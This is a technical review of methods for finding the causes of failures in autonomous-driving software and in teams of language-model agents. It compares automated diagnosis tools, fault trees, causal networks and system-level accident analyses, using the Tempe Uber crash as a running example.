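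A more basic objection is that interacting causes have no true shares to discover. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin was criticising attempts to measure how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment.

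Rothman and Greenland make the same point with chickens that develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will see the trait as genetic, because only one breed develops it. A farmer who keeps only that breed, and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, will blame the diet. The biology is identical on both farms, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to say how much of the trait is due to genes and how much to diet.

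The Shapley value would give genes and diet half each because its symmetry rule splits an interaction equally when nothing distinguishes its members, not because of any fact about chickens. Lewontin's objection therefore seems right for a single crash with joint causes. Saying that the wrong label was 33% responsible for the scooter collision adds nothing to the fact that correcting any one of the three errors would have prevented it. As Lewontin allows, the objection doesn't apply when effects add up, because each cause then contributes the same amount whatever order the causes are considered in.

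### Ranking work across many failures

The case for percentages is stronger when a company has hundreds of failures and has to decide where its engineers should look first. Because of the linearity rule, the company can calculate shares for each failure and add them up without counting any failure twice. Mei and Lin similarly average shares across many simulated economic scenarios.

Shares can also draw attention to errors that testing one repair at a time can miss. Suppose a prediction error alone causes 40 of a fleet's 100 crashes. In the other 60, perception and planning errors are both present, and either would be enough to cause the crash. Fixing only prediction would prevent 40 crashes, while fixing only perception or only planning would prevent none, so engineers might ignore the causes of most of the crashes. The Shapley value assigns 40 crashes to prediction and 30 each to perception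 and planning.

This ranking is still only a guide to what to investigate. If the company can afford one repair, prediction is the right choice. If it can afford two and chooses them by their shares, it would repair prediction and one of the others, which would prevent 40 crashes. Repairing perception and planning together would prevent 60, but the company would learn that only from the results for each combination.

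## How accurate are automated tools at finding causes in recorded failures?

Testing every combination of corrections can take 8 to 16 hours for one crash, while an automated testing tool can produce more than 100 simulated crashes in two days. Researchers have therefore built tools that identify a likely cause from the record of a failure. Some only analyze the record, and others also rerun the failure with something changed. Reported accuracy for driving systems is often above 85%, but most of those figures come from tests with one known fault per failure.

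### Reading a crash recording

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, describe a tool that works from the messages that Apollo's modules exchanged before a simulated crash. It never reruns the crash. Instead, it takes four steps:

1. It cuts the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and notes the surroundings, the nearby road users and the car's current plan in each frame.
2. It groups similar frames into segments and discards segments in which the car is far from junctions and other road users.
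3. It flags frames in which the software breaks a rule drawn from California's driver's handbook or traffic laws, for example by deciding to overtake at a junction.
4. For each flagged frame, it compares the car's planned speed with the paths that other road users took later in the recording.

The first two steps removed 62% of the recorded time before the crash and kept 94% of the critical frames. The last step checks, in order, whether the software ignored the other road user, forecast its path wrongly, chose an unsafe manoeuvre or planned an unsafe speed, and then whether the car failed to follow a sound plan. None of these five checks concerns perception, so in the scooter collision ACAV would report the wrong forecast but not the wrong label that led to it.

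ACAV found at least one such event in 103 of 110 crashes (93.6%) by unmodified Apollo software. The other seven were light scrapes. The 93.6% is the share of crashes for which the tool produced an answer, and the researchers checked the answers themselves by replaying the recordings. ACAV reported 264 events in the 103 crashes, or about 2.6 per crash. It reported that the car was out of control in all 103, because all the crashes happened in simulated rain or snow.

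The researchers then inserted eight faults into Apollo's prediction and planning modules, one at a time, and collected 1,206 more crashes. ACAV identified the inserted fault in 1,064 of them, or 88%. It did better with prediction faults (96%) than with planning faults (86%), which often caused two or three related events at once. In 15 crashes, for example, a fault that made the car overtake too readily also raised its speed, and the car skidded.

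ACAV missed the inserted fault in 142 crashes, but in 105 of those it identified related events, so an engineer who read the full report would have had a useful lead in most of the missed cases. However, these 105 cases also suggest that the tool is weakest when several things go wrong together.

HINT, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, also avoids reruns but uses language models where ACAV uses fixed checks. It turns the recording into a timeline, a bird's-eye view of the traffic and a written description of the scene. A language model lists possible faults, picks the most promising one and tests it against the recording with a prepared check. If the evidence contradicts that hypothesis, the model tries another. Otherwise, it makes the hypothesis more specific. Once HINT has settled on a module, it compares what the module's code does with the requirements in the design documents.

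Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 faults that they inserted into Apollo and on nine bugs from Apollo's history. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine historical bugs, but for only three when the researchers removed the scene description. In a test of the whole process, it ranked the faulty class (a unit of code) among its top five candidates for seven of the historical bugs and two-thirds of the inserted faults. With each of four language models, it did so for six or seven of the historical bugs.

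HINT looks for only one faulty module, and its tests left out perception faults and any failure that came more than five seconds after the faulty behaviour.

### The smallest change that prevents an accident

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that replays an accident in a simulator and searches for the smallest change to other road users, buildings, traffic lights or the weather that would have prevented it. The tool then compares the modules' messages in the accident with those in the safe run and picks the first module whose messages suddenly diverge. Finally, it restores the original scene and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident.

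In one case, a driving system called LAV stopped abruptly in a roundabout behind a red lorry. LAV uses a neural network to estimate the probability that it needs to brake, and brakes when the estimate exceeds 0.1. The lorry looked a little like a red traffic light, and the estimate stayed around 0.2. Either removing the lorry or raising the threshold prevented the stop, so ROCAS reported the lorry as the trigger and the threshold as the misconfiguration.

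A better estimate from the network would have prevented the stop too, so the estimate and the threshold were joint causes. ROCAS could report only the threshold, because it can change a system's settings but not what a network has learned.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, whose causes earlier studies had confirmed. It found the responsible setting for ten types. In one of the other two, vehicles hit the car from the side or rear, and in the other, the car left the road because it had no feasible route. They attribute both to missing features, which no change of settings could supply. Because Apollo has 1,114 settings, ROCAS narrows the search to one module. Without that step, it found nothing in 12 hours.

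A setting that prevents one accident may still be a bad fix. When LAV stopped because it had read the wrong traffic light, ROCAS raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which could make the car ignore lights it should obey. Feng and colleagues checked for new hazards with 200 slightly altered versions of the original drives, and the new settings did better than the old ones. But those drives came from cases where the old settings had failed, so they are a weak test of how the new settings would perform in ordinary driving.

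A tool may also mistake chance for a cause. One accident no longer happened when ROCAS moved a stopped car by five centimetres. That may have been just enough to cross a threshold in the planner, but ruling out ordinary variation would take repeated runs.

### Several faults within perception

In Autoware, another open-source driving system, perception alone has up to ten modules, arranged in parallel branches. One branch might detect objects with a neural network and another by grouping nearby laser points, and fusion modules then combine the results. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents IRCA, a method for finding several faults in such a system at once.

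IRCA compares each module's detections with the simulator's record and notes missing, invented, misclassified or misplaced objects. It then reruns the scene with ideal replacements. Where branches meet, it corrects one and checks whether the combined output recovers, which lets it rule out whole branches. It splits the remaining chain in two and corrects the first half. If the failure persists, the second half contains a fault. IRCA always examines the first half as well, so it keeps searching after finding one fault.

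The researchers compared IRCA with three other tools, including Wan and colleagues' tool, on scenes with one or two inserted faults. They used the F1 score, which falls when a tool flags modules that aren't faulty or misses ones that are.

| Tool | F1 score, one fault | F1 score, two faults |
|---|---|---|
| IRCA | 96.7% | 88.6% |
| AID, a general debugging method | 94.2% | 63.6% |
| RCD, which ranks likely causes | 87.1% | 59.6% |
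| Wan and colleagues' tool | 91.2% | 57.3% |

Much of the drop for Wan and colleagues' tool occurs because it names only one module. When two modules are faulty, it can find at most one of them, so its F1 score can't exceed 67% even if the module it names is always faulty.

IRCA's definition of multiple causes covers only redundant ones, where each fault could cause the failure alone, so engineers would have to correct every fault on the path IRCA reports. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some failures could occur only when faults combine, but they found no such case in Autoware and leave the problem to future research.

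Their own examples suggest that joint causes do occur there. In one, Autoware missed a cyclist beside a car because the neural network failed to detect the cyclist and the grouping method merged the cyclist with the car. Correct output from either branch could have prevented the failure, so the two faults were joint causes. IRCA treats each branch as a separate path to the failure. On perception systems of this type, it scored 90% when the researchers accepted any one complete path as the answer and 67% when they required the faults from every path.

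### Producing failures with one culprit

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts with one chosen module and searches for simulated scenes in which only that module goes wrong before a crash. It varies the weather and the routes and speeds of other vehicles, and favours scenes that come close to a collision and have large errors in the chosen module but small ones elsewhere.

MoDitector judges each module by a different standard so that it doesn't blame a module for errors inherited from another. It compares a forecast with the road user's true path, shifted by perception's position error. It counts a plan as wrong only if it runs into a road user's forecast position, and it judges control by how closely the car follows the plan.

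In tests on Pylot, an open-source driving system, MoDitector produced about 217 crashes of the intended kind across four modules, compared with 79 for the best of three other testing tools. Developers who want to improve prediction can therefore get many more relevant crashes to study.

These standards don't remove every inherited error. MoDitector scores perception by how well the detected boxes match the real objects, ignoring their labels. In the scooter collision, it would miss the wrong label and attribute the crash to the forecast that resulted from it. If the braking delay was in planning, MoDitector might miss the delay too, because a late plan doesn't necessarily cross any road user's forecast position. It could then report a crash with three causes as solely a prediction failure.

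### Failures in teams of language-model agents

Developers face a similar problem when several language-model agents share a task. One agent might search the web, another read files and a third write the answer, and a mistake can pass from one to the next as text. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed attempts at research questions by 127 teams of agents. Three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step in each of 184 failures. These labelled failures form the Who&When benchmark.

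The researchers then tested three ways of using language models to find the same answers. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On logs from Magentic-One, a carefully designed team of five agents, the highest accuracy for the step was below 9%.

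The models in these tests included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which are now well behind the best available, so the figures are a starting point for comparison but a poor guide to what current models can do. HINT got better results with newer models, but those results aren't directly comparable because HINT chooses among only a few driving modules and has prepared checks for testing them.

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If a log contains several, they treat the earliest as the right answer. However, their corrected version keeps the steps before the mistake and adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs later mistakes too, even those unrelated to the first. A harmless early slip could then count as decisive, because the later mistakes that caused the failure would be corrected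 along with it.

### Counting deviations over many runs

A developer may care more about which component is generally unreliable than about any one log. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) proposes a statistical method for pipelines of several neural networks that works without knowing the correct answers. It runs each input twice, once unchanged and once with a disturbance such as fog or blur, and checks whether each component's output stays consistent. For example, an object detector must not find new objects in the foggy image, and the boxes around objects it still finds must barely move.

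For each component i, SETA calculates a failure contribution, FCᵢ, and converts it into a share, αᵢ:

- FCᵢ = failed runs in which component i was inconsistent ÷ all failed runs
- αᵢ = FCᵢ ÷ the sum of FC for all components

Suppose 100 runs fail, and the detector is inconsistent in 80 of them and a classifier in 40. Their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, so their shares are two-thirds and one-third. Unlike a Shapley value, this calculation doesn't use runs in which somebody corrected a component. It can't distinguish a component that causes failures from one that merely goes wrong at the same time. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the shares as correlational, not causal.

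Two details make the shares harder to interpret. SETA counts a run as failed if any component is inconsistent, even if the final output is no worse. Its algorithm also adds to a component's count when the component runs on only one of the two versions. If fog makes a detector miss a speed sign, the classifier that reads speed signs never runs, and its count rises because of the detector's mistake.

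Chowdhury and D'Souza applied SETA to a railway vision system, a group of image classifiers and software that reads text in images. They checked SETA by using it to estimate the accuracy of three classifiers, and each estimate was within two percentage points of the true value. SETA ranked the wrong classifier as the least accurate, but the true accuracies of the bottom two differed by only 0.16 points. Chowdhury and D'Souza did not insert known faults to test whether the shares identified them.

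### One crash and three culprits

These tools disagree partly because they look for different things. In a hypothetical crash on a wet road, a car approaches a cyclist from behind while a lorry waits in a side road ahead. The car pulls out to overtake, the lorry emerges, and the two vehicles collide. The recording shows three abnormal events.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Crashes in 100 reruns if corrected |
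|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | Prediction forecasts that the lorry will keep waiting, so the car pulls out | 30 |
| 4 to 1 | Planning sets a speed too high for the gap | 10 |
| 6 to 0 | The car drifts a few centimetres from its planned path on the wet road | 90 |

The car crashes in 90 of 100 reruns when nothing is corrected. The wrong forecast and the excessive speed are joint causes, since correcting either usually prevents the crash, but the drift makes no difference.

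| Rule | Culprit |
|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction prevents the failure | Forecast |
| Correction that reduces failures most | Speed |
| Longest-lasting abnormal event | Drift |

Zhang and colleagues use the first rule. The second suits an engineer who can make only one repair, and Nushi and colleagues made this comparison with their captioning system. Sun and colleagues used the third to test ACAV, treating an event as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. Here the third rule selects something that wasn't a cause. This could happen with ACAV, which reported loss of control in every crash it explained in the unmodified software.

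ROCAS would probably choose the speed, because its definition accepts a change of settings only if the car behaves almost as before until shortly before the accident. Without this restriction, the tool could prevent any crash by keeping the car parked. Correcting the forecast would keep the car from pulling out, but that changes its behavior six seconds before impact, which may be too early to qualify. The same restriction could rule out a correct label in the scooter collision, because that label helped by slowing the car early.

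MoDitector would discard the crash, because more than one module erred.

The choice of rule also affects the scores. If an expert labels the forecast as the answer, a tool that names the speed gets no credit, even though it has found a but-for cause and the better repair. Some of the low step accuracy on Who&When could come from such cases, but the benchmark has only one label per failure, so we can't tell how many.

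### Why scores on inserted faults may not carry over

Inserting faults gives researchers a known answer but simplifies the problem. Zheng and colleagues kept a test case only if the car passed with the normal software and failed with the faulty version. Each of these faults therefore passes the but-for test on its own, so none of the cases has redundant causes. Some may have joint causes, if the failure also depended on another weakness in Apollo, but only the inserted fault counted as correct. The nine historical bugs went through the same filter, because the researchers recreated them by putting old code back into the latest version.

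Inserted faults can also be unusually obvious. One fault in the ACAV tests made the software ignore every road user it detected, throughout the drive. A tool that picks the longest-lasting event should find such a fault easily, but it could miss a wrong forecast that lasted one second. Sun and colleagues concede that their inserted faults don't reflect real ones, but argue that the resulting crashes resemble real ones.

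In unmodified software, several modules often err before the same collision. Wang, Cheng and colleagues ran two existing testing tools on Pylot and checked which modules had made errors before each collision. They could not assign the collision to a single module in 47 of 98 cases from one tool and 190 of 265 from the other, typically because several modules had erred.

Some of those errors were probably harmless. When the researchers added moderate errors to one module at a time in 100 safe drives, 6% to 17% of the drives failed on average, depending on the module. But this result also counts against Wan and colleagues' single-fault assumption, because it shows errors can be far more common than failures.

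Few studies directly compare how accurate tools are on inserted and historical bugs. Zheng and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the name of the faulty module and asked it to find the faulty class. Its first choice was right for 57% of the inserted bugs but only one of the nine historical bugs. The first choice of another tool, HINT, was right for 46% of the inserted bugs and five of the nine historical ones. When the tools also had to find the module, Claude Code did slightly better on the historical bugs than on the inserted ones. Nine bugs are too few to show how well scores on one kind of bug predict scores on the other.

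### How far do the experts agree?

Tests on natural failures avoid these problems, but someone has to identify the cause of each failure. For Who&When, the three experts spent 84 hours on 184 logs, about 27 minutes per log. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the same websites to find out whether an agent had overlooked information or the site had never contained it.

Each of the three experts was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed those cases until they agreed, then checked one another's remaining labels. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts disagreed on some of the uncertain cases before the discussion, but they didn't measure disagreement on the rest. Their figures therefore don't show how often three experts working separately would have chosen the same step across all 184 logs. Without that number, it is hard to say what score a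 good tool should reach.

The experts also answered a slightly different question from the one in the formal definition. They judged the logs by reading them, without rerunning the agents to see whether a correction would have led to success. Zhang and colleagues write that several agents had often made mistakes, so the experts had to select the most severe one, and that this judgement was sometimes subjective. The most severe mistake may not be the earliest decisive one. In the invented crash, one expert could reasonably choose the forecast and another the speed, and only one of these correct answers would remain after discussion.

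## What do fault trees and system-wide accident methods add?

Most of the automated tools had to identify a single module or step, and so did the experts who annotated Who&When. Safety engineers have used fault tree analysis to record combinations of errors since the early 1960s. An engineer starts from one unwanted event and works backwards through everything that could produce it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission taught the method to its staff and published a textbook on it, *Fault Tree Handbook*, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981).

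### Gates and cut sets

The unwanted event goes at the top of the tree, so engineers call it the top event. Gates connect it to the events below. With an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The tree ends at basic events, which the engineer chooses not to break down further.

A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together bring about the top event. Engineers find these sets by writing each gate as an equation, with a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, and then simplifying. The scooter collision (C) needed both a wrong label (L) and late braking (B), so its equation is C = L · B and it has one minimal cut set, {L, B}. The wrong forecast isn't a basic event, because it followed from the label. Vesely and colleagues would call it a command fault, which means that a part worked properly but at the wrong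 time or place because of a bad signal from elsewhere. In the simple model of the lorry crash (also C), the missed lorry (P) and the control fault (K) were each enough to cause the crash, so C = P + K and there are two minimal cut sets, {P} and {K}.

Errors in the same cut set are joint causes. If two separate cut sets occur together, they are redundant causes. To prevent a repeat, an engineer has to remove at least one event from every cut set that occurred, which takes one repair for the scooter and two for the lorry.

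A full tree also includes cut sets that have not occurred yet, so analysts can use it to find possible crashes that no recording contains. But the number of sets grows quickly. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and more than 64 million cut sets. Analysts therefore often keep only the sets with one, two or perhaps three events. If the events are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability is 1 in a million for a pair and 1 in a billion for a triple.

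### A fault tree for the Tempe crash

Uber's software, Volvo's emergency braking and the operator could each have kept the Uber car from hitting the woman in Tempe. If the collision is the top event T, an AND gate joins three events below it: the software (S), the braking (V) and the operator (O) each fail to prevent the collision. So T = S · V · O.

| Event | Evidence that the crash needed it |
|---|---|
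| S: Uber's software does not brake in time | Uber's rerun avoided the crash, but with all the later changes made at once |
| V: Volvo's emergency braking is off | Volvo's simulated car usually avoided her. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it much more slowly |
| O: The operator is not watching the road | The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond |

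The woman's decision to cross was also necessary for the crash, but fault trees have a separate symbol for events that engineers should expect in normal operation. The NTSB wrote that Uber should have anticipated people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people doing this.

The next level of the tree is less certain. The NTSB gives three reasons why the software never correctly predicted the woman's path. The software did not label her a pedestrian (L), it discarded her tracking history whenever the label changed (H), and it assigned no goal to people crossing away from a crosswalk (G). The official record supports all three events but doesn't show which gates connect them.

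| What would have corrected the forecast in time | Equation | Minimal cut sets for the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting any one of the three | S = L · H · G | {L, H, G, V, O} |
| A steady pedestrian label or a retained history | S = L · H | {L, H, V, O} |
| A steady pedestrian label together with the new goal | S = L + G | {L, V, O} and {G, V, O} |

The first row is doubtful, because a new goal for pedestrians would not have helped with an object that the software never labelled as a pedestrian. The second row fits the NTSB's description of the design better, because a steady pedestrian label might have been enough without the new goal. But the description doesn't establish that it would have been enough, so the third row remains possible. Uber's rerun is consistent with every row.

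Uber's one-second braking pause and its limits on hard braking don't appear in this tree, because even the looser rules that Uber adopted later would probably only have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h. If the top event were "the car hits her at more than 40 km/h", the braking rules would belong in the tree.

### Which event matters most?

Suppose a car can crash in two ways. Either a control fault loses the braking command, or the main detector and a backup detector both miss the same object. Suppose also that these three events are independent, with probabilities per drive of 0.0001 for the control fault, 0.01 for a miss by the main detector and 0.02 for a miss by the backup. The probability that both detectors miss is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the probability of a crash is about 0.0001 + 0.0002 = 0.0003 per drive.

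Vesely and colleagues measure a basic event's importance as the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing it. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) discuss two other common measures in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*. Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if the basic event is certain, minus its probability if the basic event is impossible. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the top event's probability would fall if the basic event never happened.

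| Event | Share of crash probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control fault | 33% | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Main detector misses the object | 67% | 0.02 | 3 |
| Backup detector misses the object | 67% | 0.01 | 3 |

The shares add up to 167% because the same crashes count toward both detectors' shares. Birnbaum importance ranks the control fault first because the car has no other protection against it. The other two measures rank it last because it is rare. Birnbaum importance suits an engineer looking for a missing backup, while risk reduction worth suits one who can eliminate a single error.

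### Errors that are not independent

All these calculations multiply probabilities within a cut set, which is valid only if the events are independent. Suppose a crash needs three errors, each with a probability of 0.01 per drive. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three occur in the same drive is 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose a tenth of each error's probability comes from one shared condition, such as low sun, that triggers all three errors at once. That condition has a probability of 0.001, so all three errors coincide in at least 1 in 1,000 drives on average. Each error is as common as before, so tests of each module separately would give the same results, but the crash is about 1,000 times as likely. Engineers could detect the difference by counting coincidences. In 100,000 recorded drives, they should expect about 100 triple errors with the shared condition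 and probably none without it.

Vesely and colleagues warn that when failures depend on each other, their true probabilities may be much higher than calculated. They recommend tagging each basic event with its possible common causes, such as its manufacturer, location, temperature or maintenance. An analyst then looks for cut sets in which every event shares a tag. A shared condition that triggers only some of the events in a set is less worrying, because it can't cause the top event by itself.

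For a learned system, the tags would need to include sensors and training data. If the detector and the forecasting network both learned from drives with few mobility scooters, both are likely to do badly when a scooter appears. Two detectors that use the same camera can both fail in the same glare. Even a second network with a different design may not be an independent backup if it learned from the same images with the same labelling mistakes.

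How well people supervise software can also depend on how often it fails. The NTSB cites research showing that operators are worse at detecting automation failures when failures are rare. Improving Uber's software could therefore have made its operators less attentive. In that case, multiplying the software's error rate by a fixed rate of human inattention would have overstated the benefit of the improvement.

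### What does a fault tree represent badly?

A basic event in a fault tree either happens or doesn't, whereas many errors in driving are a matter of degree. In the scooter collision, the car could have braked from the same point about 0.3 seconds late at 40 km/h, or about 0.9 seconds late at 30 km/h, and still stopped in time. No single delay defines "late braking", because the delay that causes a collision depends on the car's speed, which depends on the forecast.

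Fault trees are also limited in how they represent timing. A special gate, the priority AND, requires events to happen in a set sequence. Vesely and colleagues give the example of an American Civil War general who sent three messengers with successive versions of an order. All three arrived, but in the wrong sequence, which hurt his side in the battle. The gate can represent the sequence of arrivals but not how long each delay lasted. An ordinary tree also can't contain a loop, so an analyst would need separate events for each moment, as in a structural causal model.

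It is also hard to assign probabilities to a learned system's errors. Vesely and colleagues give typical failure rates for valves, pumps and relays, and require estimates to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. A detector's error rate can change by more than a factor of ten between a clear motorway and a crowded street at dusk, so a single figure for "detector misses object" means little without a description of the scene.

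### When every part works as designed

Fault trees suit parts that break, but the Uber car in Tempe had reported no sensor or system failures. The car industry has separate international standards for these two kinds of problem. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO 26262 covers random and systematic faults in a vehicle's components, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from foreseeable misuse and functional insufficiencies, which are limits in a system's performance or specification that can cause harm even when nothing has broken.

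A functional insufficiency usually stays hidden until a triggering condition exposes it. In the scooter case, the insufficiency is the missing label and the trigger is a mobility scooter arriving. In Tempe, the software had no goal for someone crossing away from a crosswalk, and the trigger was a woman crossing that way.

The two standards can treat the same part very differently. ISO 26262 rates a component from A to D according to how much risk its faults create, or QM if ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* points out that a perception module rated QM may still fail to identify objects under certain conditions, even without a hardware fault. An investigator who looks only for faults in the parts with high ratings could miss this failure.

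Engineers have adapted fault trees to this kind of problem by adding triggering conditions as basic events. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes one method that extends fault trees and event trees, the latter of which trace a starting event forward to its possible outcomes. But triggering conditions are rarely independent, since snow, for instance, tends to come with poor light.

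### From trees to causal networks

Gansch and colleagues therefore replace the tree with a causal Bayesian network, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One condition can affect several parts, and a variable can have more than two values. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values, so one error can make another more likely without making it certain.

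One example is a car with two sensors, each with its own detection software. The car misses an object mainly when both detectors miss it. Small or hidden objects impair the first detector, while heavy traffic and distance impair the second. Heavy traffic also hides objects, so it affects both detectors, but a fault tree of the same system treats traffic and hidden objects as independent.

This link matters when engineers estimate the value of a repair. In the network, the rate of missed objects is 2.49 times lower than average in scenes with nothing hidden. But making every object fully visible would cut the average rate by a factor of only 1.97, because scenes with nothing hidden also tend to have lighter traffic and larger objects. The network can also serve as a cut set analysis. When traffic is heavy and an object is largely hidden, the car misses objects 32 times as often as when traffic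 is light and nothing is hidden.

In a smaller example, Gansch and colleagues show that ignoring a common cause can lead to a harmful repair. A detector misses fewer objects in bright images, but only because bright images are more common in sunny weather. Brightening the images with a filter raises the rate of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, while moving them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

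All the figures in both examples are invented, and Gansch and colleagues say the method still needs testing on a real system. The method also relies on experts to draw the network's arrows. If nobody suspects that two detectors share a gap in their training data, the network will treat them as independent, as a fault tree would.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, published STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in 2004. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be software, an operator, a company or a regulator. It issues commands or rules, receives feedback, and relies on a model of what it controls. An accident can happen when a controller's commands are unsuitable, its feedback is missing or its model is wrong, even if every component meets its specification.

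Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards before an accident happens. They define the harms to prevent, diagram the controllers and the links between them, work out how each command could be unsafe, and then look for circumstances that could lead to those unsafe commands. STPA lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and the two best-documented crashes include examples of all four.

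| Unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | In Tempe, the software did not brake while it forecast that the woman would stay out of the car's path |
| Given when it causes harm | In San Francisco, the software told the car to pull over with a woman underneath |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | In Tempe, the software held back the brakes for a second after it registered an emergency |
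| Stopped too soon or continued too long | In San Francisco, the car stayed stopped for less than a tenth of a second |

This list covers timing, which fault trees handle poorly, and an analyst can use it without knowing error rates. Gansch and colleagues report that ISO 21448 recommends STPA along with an adapted form of fault tree. However, STPA gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show which of many possible scenarios deserves attention first.

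CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) applies the same model after an accident. The investigator asks what each controller was responsible for, what information it had and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. In the Tempe crash, feedback was missing at several levels. The operator got no alert when the braking pause began. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the video. Arizona's rules did not require its transport department to collect applications for tests, so the state had little information about how Uber managed the risks.

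Two other methods produce a diagram of many causes. In why-because analysis, which the computer scientist Peter Ladkin developed, an investigator draws an arrow from one event to another only if the second would not have happened without the first, then checks that the listed causes are together sufficient. The first check is the but-for test, so the investigator would draw no arrow from either error in the lorry crash, but the second check would show that the list of causes was incomplete. In AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, an investigator sorts decisions and events into levels, from equipment and drivers up to company management and government, and draws the influences between them. AcciMap covers more of the organisation but has a looser standard for what counts as a cause.

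### Do different methods find different causes?

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe crash, including fault trees, CAST and AcciMap. They judged that only CAST and AcciMap covered every level from equipment to government. AcciMap and fault trees scored highest on methodological criteria such as ease of checking, and AcciMap scored highest overall. Their AcciMap contains 39 decisions, actions and events, and they used it to suggest 21 changes.

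These scores are the researchers' own judgments. One set of criteria came from Rasmussen's theory of accidents, on which AcciMap is based, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that AcciMap's good result on those criteria is perhaps unsurprising. They worked from a short preliminary report and news coverage, before the final official report came out. They state that the road had no lighting, but the NTSB found that street lights lit the area. A wide-ranging diagram can give a mistake like this the same weight as a well-supported cause.

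For most of the methods, Stanton and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether different analysts would reach the same result or whether that result would be right. Fault trees at least provide an easy way to check some disagreements, which AcciMaps lack. Two analysts can draw trees that look different but are logically equivalent, in which case the minimal cut sets will be identical. If the cut sets differ, the analysts can see which combinations they disagree about.

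### The case against root cause analysis

Many accident researchers think that root cause analysis, as organisations usually practise it, is too narrow. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) identify eight problems with its use in healthcare, the first being that its name encourages a search for a single root cause. They also argue that many investigations are of poor quality and open to political pressure, and that the resulting safety measures are often weak. In their view, hospitals copied the method from other industries without enough attention to what made it work there.

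A popular version called "5 whys" follows a single chain of causes, so it can miss how errors combine. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why about each answer, usually five times. For the scooter collision, one investigator might go from the impact to the wrong forecast, the wrong label and the missing category. Another might go from the impact to late braking and some delay in the software. Both chains are true, but neither investigator would learn that the crash needed both. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, notes that the World Health Organization and England's National Health Service promote the technique, although its popularity doesn't rest on evidence that it works.

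An organisation can also set an investigation's limits so that it never reaches some of the causes, as with Exponent's analysis for Cruise.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit* (2016) accepts that root cause analysis has most of the pitfalls that Peerally and colleagues describe, but argues that it is probably the most important learning tool for an organisation with a good safety culture. On this view, the remedy is to investigate better and to stop expecting a single answer.

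A wider investigation still has to identify the specific technical cause, because a finding of "inadequate safety culture" doesn't tell an engineer what to repair in a forecasting routine. Stanton and colleagues suggest 21 changes, but none of them mentions the changing labels or the discarded tracking history. The closest is a call for Uber to analyse its human and technical risks. Their suggestions would have put a second person in the car and left Volvo's emergency braking on, either of which might have saved the woman. But the software would still have discarded the record of her movements each time it changed her label.

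## What is lost when one network perceives, predicts and plans?

Investigators of the Tempe crash could see that Uber's software had discarded the tracking history, because it recorded the labels and forecasts that passed from one stage to the next. An end-to-end system may produce no list of objects, or one that its planner never uses, so how much an investigator can find out depends on the design.

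### Three designs

UniAD and VAD, both from 2023, each combine perception, prediction and planning in one network that still outputs objects, a map and forecasts. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) says that "task queries" connect UniAD's parts. These are lists of numbers whose meaning the network develops during training. People can read the boxes and forecasts that the network decodes from the queries, but the planner uses the queries themselves.

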